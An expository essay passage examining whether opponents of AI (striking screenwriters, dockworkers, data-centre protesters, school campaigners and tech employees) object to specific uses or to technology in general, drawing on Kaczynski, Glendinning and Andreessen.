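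AI developers have also objected to particular uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a letter in which nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. They were responding to a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

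### Opponents of technology in general

Some people do oppose modern technology as a whole. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, argued in his manifesto that society can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine, for example, depends on the same industrial system as the rest. For someone who accepts this argument, objecting only to particular uses of AI makes no sense. Even Kaczynski accepted simple tools that a small community could make for itself, so he opposed industrial technology rather than every invention.

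The psychologist Chellis Glendinning proposed a peaceful programme in her 1990 *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. She wrote that neo-Luddites were not anti-technology, but this means little because she also called for the dismantling of nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, as well as television. The range of things campaigners want to stop is therefore better evidence than how they describe themselves. Screenwriters who want control over AI in their scripts want to restrict far less than Glendinning did.

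It is hard to know how many opponents of AI share such views. A person who rejects industrial society could join a campaign against a data centre and talk only about its water use, because that argument is more likely to persuade local residents.

### Are the specific demands a pretext?

Some technology enthusiasts think that most campaigners oppose technology in general. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that society had suffered a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life", under names including sustainability, tech ethics and existential risk. If he is right, meeting any one demand would be pointless, because opponents would soon make another.

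Campaigns sometimes change their main argument, as the Tucson opponents did, but a group can do this without any of its members changing their minds. Suppose 100 residents oppose a data centre, 20 because of water, 40 because of electricity bills and 40 because of noise. If the company solves the water problem, the 20 may stop campaigning, while the other 80 will still object to the bills and noise. It will look to the company as if its opponents have invented new complaints.

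The campaigners' aims also conflict, which would be hard to explain if they belonged to a single hostile movement. Many authors want AI companies to pay them for their books, so they have a reason to want the companies to make money. Many of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for companies that need more data centres, while residents are trying to keep data centres out.

The strongest evidence against the argument that specific objections are a pretext for a general dislike of technology is that some campaigners settled. Screenwriters went back to work under a contract that permits AI, and dockworkers accepted some automation. Both unions gave up demands that someone determined to keep the technology out would have held on to. Their members may still privately dislike technology, since people on strike also need their wages and could have settled for that reason.

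School campaigns may provide a clearer test, because New York and Los Angeles have a year to develop longer-term policies on AI. If good trials show that the tools are safe and useful, and parents who supported the moratoriums then accept the tools, their complaint about untested products will have been sincere. If these parents want the bans extended regardless of the results, Andreessen's explanation will look more plausible, at least for them.
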